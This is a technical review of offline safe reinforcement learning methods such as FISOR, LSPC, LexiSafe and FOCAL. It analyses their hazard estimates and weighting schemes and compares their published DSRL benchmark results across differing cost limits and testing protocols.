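A state is *feasible* if this value is zero or less, meaning some policy can avoid every future violation. If the value is positive, a violation is unavoidable. FISOR sets h to −1 for safe states and 25 for unsafe ones, so safe and unsafe values lie on opposite sides of zero and small errors matter less. FISOR trains the value function with the update rule that PROCO later used on simulated violations.

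FISOR then imitates the recorded actions with different weights in the two regions:

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a))\cdot\mathbb{1}[Q_h(s,a)\le 0] & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0\\[2pt] \exp(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0\end{cases}$$

$Q_h$ is the hazard of taking action $a$, and $A_r$ and $A_h$ are the action's advantages in reward and hazard. In a feasible state, the policy favors high-reward actions among those that keep it feasible. In an infeasible state, it favors actions that limit the hazard, regardless of reward. FISOR needs no multiplier because it never trades reward against cost.

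The weak point is the estimate of $V_h$. It should be the hazard of the best recorded action, but FISOR uses expectile regression, which gives hazards below the estimate nine times the weight of those above it. Suppose that braking at a corner has a hazard of −1 and that not braking makes a crash unavoidable, with a hazard of 25:

| Share of recorded drivers who braked | Estimated $V_h$ | Classification |
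|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.7 | feasible |
| 50% | 1.6 | infeasible |
| 5% | 16.6 | infeasible |

The corner is feasible in all three cases, since braking always works. The estimate is correct only if at least 74% of drivers braked.

FISOR would still learn to brake at the corner, because with 5% braking it gives braking the maximum weight of 150 and not braking a weight of practically zero. However, the update rule passes the false hazard back to the states before the corner, where FISOR may then ignore reward unnecessarily. A scarcity of safe trajectories should therefore mainly make FISOR too cautious, provided that the few examples of braking are enough to estimate its hazard accurately.

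The DSRL results fit this expectation. FISOR was within the average limit on all 26 tasks, but its average reward was only between 0.30 and 0.39 in each simulator. On the Swimmer velocity task, it had no cost and a reward of −0.04.

FISOR did not achieve state-wise safety on most tasks. Its measured cost was zero on only seven of the 26, and on CarPush2 it had about nine violations per episode. Zheng and colleagues say this is because the method checks for hazards only in recorded states, while the policy may reach others, and because limited data give only an approximate hazard value.

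Their ablations show which parts matter:

- With an ordinary cost value in place of $V_h$, reward fell on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and two of the policies became unsafe.
- Without training in infeasible states, the policy exceeded the limit on five of six car tasks, because it had not learned how to recover.

A state-wise constraint is not enough by itself. Zheng and colleagues also combined a hazard critic with a multiplier and a penalty for departing from the data, and trained all the parts together. The resulting method was safe on 13 of 26 tasks, but its reward never exceeded 0.02 on those 13, much like CPQ. On CarCircle, its normalised cost was 45.11. FISOR's advantage seems to come largely from learning the hazard values, the reward values and the policy separately.

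### Restricting the policy to a space of safe actions

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, which again uses average cost but keeps the policy close to a safer version of the recorded behaviour.

LSPC trains a conditional variational autoencoder to rebuild each recorded action from the state and a short code z. It multiplies the training loss for each action by

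$$\exp\big(b\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))\big)$$

where b is a constant. Actions with a lower predicted cost than usual for their state count for more. After training, codes near zero should produce typical actions of this safer policy.

The method has two versions. LSPC-S draws codes at random from a small region around zero. LSPC-O trains another network to choose the highest-reward code in that region. Neither version uses κ, so each applies the same policy at every cost limit.

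The weights are based on cost predictions, and these are the estimates that depend on safe examples. If 5% of drivers braked, the weight for braking must be 361 times the weight for not braking for the autoencoder to output braking 95% of the time. If the ratio is much lower, the typical action is still not to brake. Keeping codes close to zero would then make the policy less safe, because it removes unusual actions such as braking. A shortage of safe examples could therefore lead to constraint violations.

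Koirala and colleagues prove a limit on such violations:

$$V_c^\pi - \kappa \le \frac{2C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2/2}\right)$$

ε₁ bounds the divergence between the learned policy and the safe policy from the autoencoder, and ε₂ bounds the divergence between that safe policy and π\*. They argue that the autoencoder's policy should be closer to π\* than the raw data are. This is plausible, but they assume the two bounds and do not derive them from the amount of safe data. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum step cost of 1, the fraction is 20,000, while discounted cost can never exceed 100. The bound is uninformative unless the term in brackets is below 0.005.

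In their tests on 28 DSRL tasks, averaged over three limits, LSPC-O was safe on all 28 and LSPC-S on 27:

| Simulator | BC-Safe: reward / normalised cost | FISOR | LSPC-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.72 / 0.29 |
| Safety-Gymnasium (11 tasks) | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.20 |

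The large gain is on MetaDrive, where most trajectories are safe at looser limits. On BallRun, which has few safe trajectories, LSPC-O had zero cost but a reward of only 0.14, half that of BC-Safe. The method was too cautious there, contrary to what the weight calculation suggests.

LSPC's safety is less certain at stricter cost limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, by Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, reports that LSPC was safe on only 15 of 26 tasks at limits of 10 and 5. The stricter limits explain part of this. A policy with an average cost of 13.7 would have a mean normalised cost of 0.40 over limits of 20, 40 and 80, but 1.37 at a limit of 10. The reported values for CarGoal1 are close to these, at 0.40 and 1.17. On CarButton1, however, normalised cost rose from 0.11 to 3.36, about nine times as much as the stricter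 limit can explain, so differences between the training runs must also have contributed.

### Ranking safety before reward

LSPC uses separate networks for safety and reward. LexiSafe, by Yang and colleagues, trains one policy for both and puts safety first. In its safety phase, it minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp(-b_c A_c(s,a))\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

where $A_c$ is the action's cost advantage, meaning how much more cost it brings than is usual in that state. In the reward phase, it fine-tunes the same network by minimising

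$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp\big(b_r A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)\big)\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

The constants $b_c$ and $b_r$ set how uneven the weights are. The printed reward loss is missing its leading minus sign, and training without it would make good actions less likely.

The cost term in the reward phase is meant to stop the policy forgetting what it learned about safety, but it also makes the ranking less than strict. Suppose $b_r$ is 1 and an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2. With λ = 0.5, its weight is 7.4, compared with 1 for an average action, so the policy moves towards it. With λ = 2, the weight falls to 0.37. Safety comes first only if λ is large enough, so LexiSafe still depends on a multiplier.

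Estimates of the cost advantages of safe actions depend on the few safe examples. Yang and colleagues assume that the data cover safe behaviour well enough, and their error bound for critics loosens when safe steps are a small share of the data. Errors in the cost advantages could then lead the policy to violate constraints, while a multiplier estimated from the costs of unsafe data could grow too large and make the policy too cautious.

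LexiSafe was safe on all 12 tasks in its main test, which used the benchmark's usual limits and five training runs per task:

| Task | BC-Safe: reward / normalised cost | LSPC-O | LexiSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.27 / 1.46 | 0.14 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| BallCircle | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.61 |
| AntRun | 0.65 / 1.09 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| DroneCircle | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.18 |
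| Swimmer | 0.51 / 1.07 | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.51 / 0.92 |

It generally used more of the permitted cost than LSPC-O and earned more reward. On Swimmer, this left little margin.

A version for several costs handles them in order of importance. Yang and colleagues tested it on a MetaDrive task with separate costs for crashing and speeding. Whichever cost was ranked first fell below its limit first, followed by the other, and reward then rose while both stayed within their limits. Weighted penalties failed to achieve this in the same study. Most trajectories for this task are safe at looser limits, so the experiment does not show that the ordering works when most trajectories are unsafe.

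### Using gradients instead of exponential weights

FISOR, LSPC and LexiSafe all weight recorded actions by the exponential of an estimated advantage, which magnifies errors. Keswani and colleagues calculate by how much. If the errors are normally distributed with no bias and a standard deviation σ, and τ is the temperature that divides the advantage, the variance of a training update is proportional to

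$$e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2}\big(e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2}-1\big)$$

Some methods weight each action in the dataset by exp(Â/τ), where Â is the action's estimated advantage and τ is a temperature. If the errors in Â are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, raising σ from τ to 2τ multiplies the variance of the weight by more than 600. This matters for rare safe actions, whose estimates are likely to have the largest errors. In practice, implementations cap the weights, which limits the variance but gives the same weight to every action that reaches the cap, even if some are better than others.

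Their method, FOCAL, keeps FISOR's hazard critics but trains an autoencoder with the critics' gradients, which show how a small change to an action would affect its predicted reward or hazard. For a recorded action a and its reconstruction â, FOCAL minimises

$$\begin{cases}\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a) & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)\le 0\\[2pt]\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)>0\end{cases}$$

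plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The squared distance holds the policy near the data, and the other term moves it towards more reward or less hazard. Doubling σ multiplies FOCAL's bound on the variance from critic errors by only four.

FOCAL leaves out all other steps. It therefore never imitates an action that looks unsafe in a feasible state, which protects it when most actions there are unsafe. It also leaves out actions that look safe in a state that looks infeasible, because Keswani and colleagues treat this combination as a contradiction between the critics. But FOCAL uses the same hazard values and expectile as FISOR, so at the corner where 5% of drivers braked, $V_h$ is 16.6 and the hazard of braking is −1. FOCAL would therefore discard the braking examples, which are the safe ones. It would then learn only from drivers who did not brake, with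 a gradient pushing it away from their actions, and this could lead to violations.

Keswani and colleagues tested the exclusion on the Ant velocity task, where it affected less than 5% of the steps. Removing it made little difference, but its effect could be larger where safe actions are rare.

When the trained policy runs, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those with a hazard of at most zero. If none qualifies, it picks the least hazardous. It can choose a rare safe action, but only if that action is among the candidates. If each candidate has a 5% chance of being a braking action, the 16 candidates include at least one braking action in 56% of cases.

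FOCAL also samples codes closer to zero when a state looks more dangerous, which makes the candidate actions more typical. Keswani and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with fixed spreads of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. On DroneRun, normalised cost rose from 0.80 to 1.26 and then 1.33 as the fixed spread narrowed, so typical actions were not the safest. The adaptive rule had a normalised cost of 0.58.

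FOCAL was within the average limit on all 26 tasks tested, at κ = 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and κ = 5 elsewhere:

| Simulator | FISOR: reward / normalised cost | FOCAL: reward / normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

It earned more reward than FISOR in the first two simulators, but on MetaDrive it had more violations for about the same reward. FISOR's scores match those that Zheng and colleagues published on every task the two studies share, so they are not an independent test of FISOR. Some policies were also unsafe even though the average cost was within the limit. On CarGoal2, the normalised cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10, so one of the three policies must have had almost twice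 the permitted cost.

FOCAL does not guarantee safety in every state. On DroneRun, CarCircle and AntCircle, Keswani and colleagues checked every step that came before a violation in the same episode. The hazard critic had classified the chosen action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of those steps. It also classified 22% to 32% of safe steps as dangerous.

Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL and FISOR on random quarters of four datasets. Both methods stayed within the cost limits, although FISOR's normalised cost rose from 0.03 to 0.67 on AntRun and FOCAL's rose from 0.00 to 0.53 on DroneCircle. A random quarter has fewer safe trajectories but about the same proportion of them, so this experiment tests the effect of having little data more than the effect of having mostly unsafe data.

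FOCAL was also trained on only the lowest-cost 20% of trajectories from three velocity tasks. It had no violations with either the full or the reduced data, but with the reduced data its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on Ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper, and barely changed on HalfCheetah. The higher-cost trajectories evidently did not make FOCAL unsafe on these tasks, and those from Ant and Hopper probably contained useful behaviour, although the smaller dataset may explain part of the lost reward. Speeding can be detected from a single step, so harmless steps are easier to identify here than in tasks where the mistake comes long before the violation.

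## How the methods compare across benchmarks

Most studies of offline safe reinforcement learning use the same DSRL datasets, but each sets its own testing rules. The same method can therefore count as safe on a task in one study and unsafe in another. Differences in cost limits, tasks and ranking criteria explain much of the disagreement about which methods are best, but a few published scores are still hard to reconcile.

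### Three testing protocols

| | Bai and colleagues | Haroon and Fleming | Liu and colleagues (GAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the main comparison | 34, from all three simulators | 15, from Safety-Gymnasium | 12, from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium |
| Cost limits | 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium; 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere | 20 for velocity tasks, 25 for the rest | 10%, 20% and 30% of a task's maximum cost ("tight"); 70%, 80% and 90% ("loose") |
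| Reported cost | Mean over the three limits | Cost at the one limit | Mean over each set of three limits |
| Training runs | 5 for RCDT | 5 for cloning methods; 3 for CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE | 5 |
| Reward scale | 0 is the lowest recorded return, 1 the highest | Raw return | 1 is the highest recorded return |

The reward scales are easy to confuse. If recorded returns run from 20 to 60, a return of 40 scores 0.50 on the scale used by Bai and colleagues and 0.67 on the one used by Liu and colleagues.

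The studies also differ in which methods they retrain for each cost limit. Bai and colleagues trained CDT and RCDT once per dataset and changed only the cost target for each limit, but they trained CPQ, TraC and several others separately for each limit. Retraining lets a method adapt to each limit, but it takes three times as many training runs.

They took some of the other methods' scores from earlier papers and do not say which. Their averages for BC-Safe and FISOR on Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive are identical to those Koirala and colleagues published. When such tables agree, the scores may therefore come from the same experiment.

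### What averages can hide

Suppose a policy has the same average cost C whatever the limit. Its mean normalised cost over limits of 20, 40 and 80 is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right) \approx \frac{C}{34.3}$$

so any cost up to 34.3 counts as safe. A policy with a cost of 34 passes, although it has 1.7 times the permitted cost at κ = 20. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, the threshold is 17.1.

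The choice of limits can change the verdict on a method even if its behaviour barely changes. Liu and colleagues tested the same eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks under tight and loose limits:

| Method | Tight: safe tasks | Tight: reward / normalised cost | Loose: safe tasks | Loose: reward / normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 4 | 0.39 / 1.42 | 7 | 0.52 / 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.59 / 2.26 | 8 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
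| CDT | 3 | 0.67 / 1.12 | 8 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| FISOR | 8 | 0.36 / 0.03 | 8 | 0.36 / 0.03 |
| GAS | 8 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 8 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

With looser limits, COptiDICE was safe on eight tasks instead of two, but its reward changed by at most 0.02 on six of them. It probably behaved much as before and was safe on more tasks only because the limits were looser. FISOR does not use κ, so its reward did not increase when the limits loosened.

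Averages over tasks also obscure how often a method exceeds the cost limit. In the Safety-Gymnasium results from Bai and colleagues, RCDT had an average cost of 0.95, which is within the limit, but exceeded the limit on four of the 17 tasks, with costs between 1.62 and 2.46. FISOR was safe on 11 of the same 17 tasks, even though its average cost was 3.81, far above the limit.

Counting safe tasks avoids both problems but ignores reward. CPQ was safe on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but its average reward was −0.06. On DroneRun at κ = 10, Haroon and Fleming reduced average cost from 36.5 to zero by cloning selected trajectories. The resulting policy counts as a success by this measure, even though the return fell from 383 to 42.

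A safe average is also weak evidence that any single episode will be safe. Haroon and Fleming pooled the test episodes from their 15 tasks and calculated upper confidence limits on the share that exceeded κ. The limits were 63% for a policy cloned from all the data, 24% for BC-Safe and 22% for certified safety curation, so even the two safer methods may exceed κ in about one episode in five.

### The 34-task comparison

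Bai and colleagues ran the broadest of the three comparisons. The table gives average reward and normalised cost, with the number of safe tasks in brackets:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (17 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.40 / 0.74 (14) | 0.52 / 0.82 (6) | 0.18 / 0.58 (8) |
| CDT | 0.55 / 1.09 (9) | 0.61 / 0.77 (7) | 0.40 / 0.95 (7) |
| CPQ | 0.21 / 1.70 (7) | 0.33 / 1.15 (4) | −0.06 / 0.06 (9) |
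| FISOR | 0.42 / 3.81 (11) | 0.39 / 0.03 (8) | 0.36 / 0.08 (9) |
| TraC | 0.46 / 0.93 (13) | 0.61 / 0.56 (8) | 0.53 / 0.54 (9) |
| RCDT | 0.59 / 0.95 (13) | 0.63 / 0.68 (7) | 0.69 / 0.71 (9) |

RCDT had the highest average reward in every simulator. TraC was safe on the most tasks, 30 of 34. RCDT was safe on 29, BC-Safe and FISOR on 28 each, CDT on 23, and CPQ on 20.

RCDT's largest lead over TraC is on MetaDrive, where most trajectories are safe at looser limits. Two datasets with few safe trajectories give a better idea of how the methods handle scarcity:

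| Method | PointCircle1 | BallRun |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.41 / 0.16 | 0.27 / 1.46 |
| CDT | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.37 / 0.62 |
| CPQ | 0.43 / 0.75 | 0.22 / 1.27 |
| FISOR | 0.43 / 14.93 | 0.18 / 0.00 |
| TraC | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.49 |
| RCDT | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.39 / 0.64 |

On both, CDT did almost as well as RCDT, so RCDT's additions to CDT made little difference. The two methods earned more than the others. But these results are averages over three limits, and the loosest limit leaves many more safe trajectories than the strictest.

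### The 15-task comparison

Haroon and Fleming's results for CDT were much less favourable. When each method was trained for the task's own limit, CDT was safe on five of 15 tasks, CPQ on four and COptiDICE on two. Certified safety curation and BC-Safe, which both clone selected trajectories, were each safe on 12.

Three of CPQ's four safe policies barely performed the task. On Ant, for example, CPQ had no cost but a return of −3,000, compared with 2,876 for a policy cloned from all the data. CDT's five safe policies performed well, and all had higher returns than the policies from certified safety curation.

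CDT was weakest on the eight Goal and Button tasks, where lowering its cost target hardly reduced its actual cost. On CarGoal1, its average cost was 37.8 with a target of 25 and 40.9 with a target of 5. Haroon and Fleming argue that these datasets do not contain the combinations of return and cost that CDT tries to reproduce. Luck may also contribute, since copying a trajectory that was safe only because its random layout was easy would not help in a crowded layout.

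### Why the rankings differ

The two studies share 11 tasks and four of the methods. On those tasks, both put the methods in the same order by number of safe tasks:

| Method | Bai and colleagues: safe, of 11 shared tasks | Haroon and Fleming: safe, of 11 shared tasks | Haroon and Fleming: safe, of 4 Button tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| CDT | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| CPQ | 5 | 4 | 0 |
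| COptiDICE | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from which tasks they include and how they judge the methods. Bai and colleagues left out the Button tasks, on which CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE all failed. They also compare safe methods mainly by reward, which favours RCDT, while Haroon and Fleming put safety first, which favours selection. In both studies, BC-Safe is safe on more tasks than CDT.

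The different cost limits explain part of the remaining disagreement between the studies. CDT was safe on Swimmer, PointCircle2 and PointGoal1 only in the study by Bai and colleagues. Its average costs in the other study were 23, 28 and 37. Dividing each cost by limits of 20, 40 and 80 and averaging the results would give 0.68, 0.81 and 1.07, so CDT would count as safe on the first two tasks. This calculation is rough because CDT may incur more cost when the limit is looser.

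Different cost limits do not explain every difference between the published results. At κ = 10, Haroon and Fleming found CDT unsafe on BallRun, BallCircle, CarCircle and CarRun, while Chen and colleagues found it unsafe only on CarRun. Both used the same datasets and limit, so the likely causes are training settings, return targets and chance. Some results were also close to the limit. Haroon and Fleming report CDT's average cost on CarCircle as 11.1 in one table and 8.9 in another, both for a cost target of 10.

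Neither study compares the leading methods directly. Haroon and Fleming did not test RCDT, TraC or FISOR, and Bai and colleagues did not test certified safety curation.

### One method, two very different scores

On PointCircle1, FISOR has a normalised cost of 14.93 in the study by Bai and colleagues and 1.23 at the tight limits used by Liu and colleagues. The first score is 12 times the second. FISOR also did far worse in the first study on the other three Safety-Gymnasium Circle tasks:

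| Task | Bai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, tight limits |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 14.93 | 1.23 |
| PointCircle2 | 18.02 | 1.42 |
| CarCircle1 | 10.52 | 2.15 |
| CarCircle2 | 12.78 | 0.40 |

The cost limits on PointCircle1 were probably almost the same, so they are unlikely to explain the difference in results. COptiDICE, which all three studies tested, allows a rough check. Its average cost was 192 in the study by Haroon and Fleming, and its tight-limit score of 5.76 in the GAS study corresponds to 94% of the task's maximum cost. If COptiDICE behaved similarly in both, the maximum is about 204 and the tight limits in the GAS study are about 20, 41 and 61. Bai and colleagues used 20, 40 and 80.

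The score of 14.93 is suspicious. If the policy behaves the same at each limit, a mean score of 14.93 over those limits implies an average cost of 512, two and a half times the estimated maximum. The scores for CarCircle1 and CarCircle2 imply costs of 361 and 438, also above those tasks' maximums of 250 and 400.

The score of 14.93 is more plausible if it was calculated with a single cost limit of 10, which FISOR's original tests used in Safety-Gymnasium. It would then mean an average cost of 149, close to the 156 that Haroon and Fleming measured for a policy cloned from all the data. The score may have been copied from a study that used a limit of 10, but nothing confirms this.

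A cost of 149 would also fit FISOR's score at the loose limits in the GAS study:

| Limits | Expected score for a cost of 149 | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 10 | 14.9 | 14.93 |
| Loose limits | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tight limits | 4.5 | 1.23 |

Only the tight-limit score, then, does not fit. It implies an average cost of about 41, even though FISOR ignores κ and earned the same reward, 0.73, under both sets of limits. The standard deviation between training runs was only 0.39, so ordinary variation does not seem to explain the gap.

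The rewards do not fully agree either. Bai and colleagues report a reward of 0.43 for FISOR, whereas the 0.73 converts to about 0.58 on their scale, based on methods that all three studies tested. FISOR's policies therefore probably differed between the studies, possibly because of training settings.

Both studies do agree that FISOR is unsafe on PointCircle1 at strict limits. On CarCircle2, they disagree even about that.

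### Tests that change the data mix

Standard DSRL datasets do not show what happens to a method as safe trajectories become scarcer. Several studies have altered the data, but they changed different things:

| Study | What changed | Tasks | Result | Safe fraction varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and Fleming | Cloned equally many trajectories, either all safe or chosen at random | 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | Safe on 12 tasks with safe data, on 1 with random data | **Yes** |
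| Haroon and Fleming | Trained on selections that were 12% to 45% unsafe | 8 velocity and Goal tasks | CDT failed more often than cloning on the less pure selections | **Yes**, but most of the data stayed safe |
| Haroon and Fleming | Removed safe or unsafe trajectories to reach eight different mixes | 9 velocity and Goal tasks | Certificates became rare as the unsafe share rose | **Yes**, but without training new policies |
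| Yao and colleagues | Removed high-return trajectories from the lower half of the cost range | 6 Run and Circle tasks | Only OASIS was safe on all six | **Yes**, by an unstated amount |
| Xue and colleagues | Removed unsafe data, then restored 10% to 100% of it | Safety-Gymnasium tasks | PROCO's costs rose moderately as unsafe data returned | **Yes**, but unsafe data were the scarce kind |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kept the lowest-cost 20% of trajectories | 3 velocity tasks | FOCAL stayed safe but lost reward on two | **Yes**, towards safer data |
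| Bai and colleagues | Removed trajectories according to their return | 5 velocity tasks | RCDT was safe on all 30 altered datasets, CDT on 28 | Only indirectly |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kept a random quarter of the data | 4 tasks | FOCAL and FISOR stayed safe | No |
| Seo and colleagues | Reduced the number of labelled safe demonstrations | 6 Circle and velocity tasks | DexDICE was safe with six but struggled with two | No |
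| Burnwal and colleagues | Reduced the unsafe examples from 50 to 5 | PointCircle2 | OSIL declined gradually | No |

The first test in the table gives the clearest evidence that the mix of safe and unsafe trajectories affects results, because it holds the amount of data fixed. For each task, Haroon and Fleming counted the safe trajectories and drew the same number at random from the whole dataset. The random sets had roughly the original share of unsafe trajectories, while BC-Safe's had none. BC-Safe's much better results must therefore come from the mix, not the size of the training set. But the test compares only two mixes per task, and only for behavior cloning.

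Their selections cover more of the range in between. Across 235 pairs of a selection and the policy cloned from it, the unsafe share of the selection explained 41% of the variation in cost within tasks. Cost did not always rise with the unsafe share. On PointGoal2, CDT's average cost was 27.0 at an unsafe share of 26%, 14.2 at 32% and 33.3 at 37%. The selections also differed in size, which may partly explain these differences.

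In the test with eight mixes, Haroon and Fleming built 198 versions of their datasets and repeated the random draw of 200 labels on each. Almost every draw produced a certificate when about 5% of the highest-scoring trajectories were unsafe, but at most 8% of draws did when more than 25% were unsafe.

More labels help only if the highest-scoring trajectories are pure enough. Certifying half of all draws took about 140 labels on PointGoal1, where the best selection was 13 percentage points below the 25% limit, and 1,064 on CarGoal2, where it was 4 points below. On tasks where no selection was below the limit, 3,200 labels were not enough.

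A stronger test would combine these designs by holding κ and dataset size fixed, lowering the safe fraction in steps to a few percent, and retraining methods from several families at each step.

### Tuning without a simulator

Published results may be better than someone with only recorded data would get, because researchers can test a finished policy in the simulator and try another setting if it is unsafe.

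Random variation alone can make tuning look effective. Suppose three settings all have a true normalised cost of 1.10, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The lowest of the three measurements will be about 0.93 on average. A researcher who picked that setting and reported the same measurement would call an unsafe policy safe.

RCDT has a weight that controls how strongly predicted return guides the policy. Bai and colleagues used an automated search to set it to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for each task. If the search ran candidate policies in the simulator, a user with only offline data could not repeat it.

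Whether CDT is safe can depend heavily on its cost target. When Haroon and Fleming picked the safest target for each task, CDT was safe on seven of the 15 tasks instead of five. At κ = 10, it was safe on one of five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a target of 10 and on all five with a target of 2.

Setting the target to a fifth or a quarter of κ would have worked just as well as picking targets task by task. It made CDT safe on all 12 of these tasks, usually with little loss of reward. An offline user could follow this rule on a new task, but finding it required tests in a simulator, and it failed on every Goal and Button task.

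When certified safety curation cannot certify a selection, it falls back on a cautious one. Haroon and Fleming also tried a looser fallback, which cut average cost on Swimmer from 58.9 to 18.0 but raised it on Hopper from 3.4 to 43.8. With the better fallback for each task, the Swimmer and Hopper policies would both have been safe. They kept the original rule for every task and reported Swimmer as a failure, which gives a fairer estimate of the method's performance than choosing fallbacks after seeing the results.

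Measurements made without a simulator are a weak substitute for testing in one. Haroon and Fleming checked how well separately trained versions of their safety score agreed. Of the nine tasks they checked, agreement was highest on Swimmer, which had the largest cost relative to κ, and lowest on PointGoal2, where the policy was safe. Predictions from a cost critic are no more dependable, because they are least accurate where safe data are scarce.

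A user would learn more from a limited number of supervised trials. If a policy stays within the cost limit κ in 22 independent trials, its chance of exceeding κ in any one trial is below 10%, with 90% confidence. Bounding the average cost takes far more trials, because a few very bad episodes can dominate it. Haroon and Fleming ran each policy for 2,000 episodes, but confirmed that every training run kept its average cost within the limit on only 10 of the 12 tasks that looked safe.

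These trials and all the scores in the three main comparisons came from simulators. Simulators supply exact costs and keep the same physics from data collection to testing, whereas a real robot may have faulty sensors, worn parts or unrecorded near misses. DexDICE's mobile robot completed all ten real-world trials without coming too close to an obstacle, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 21% at the same level of confidence.
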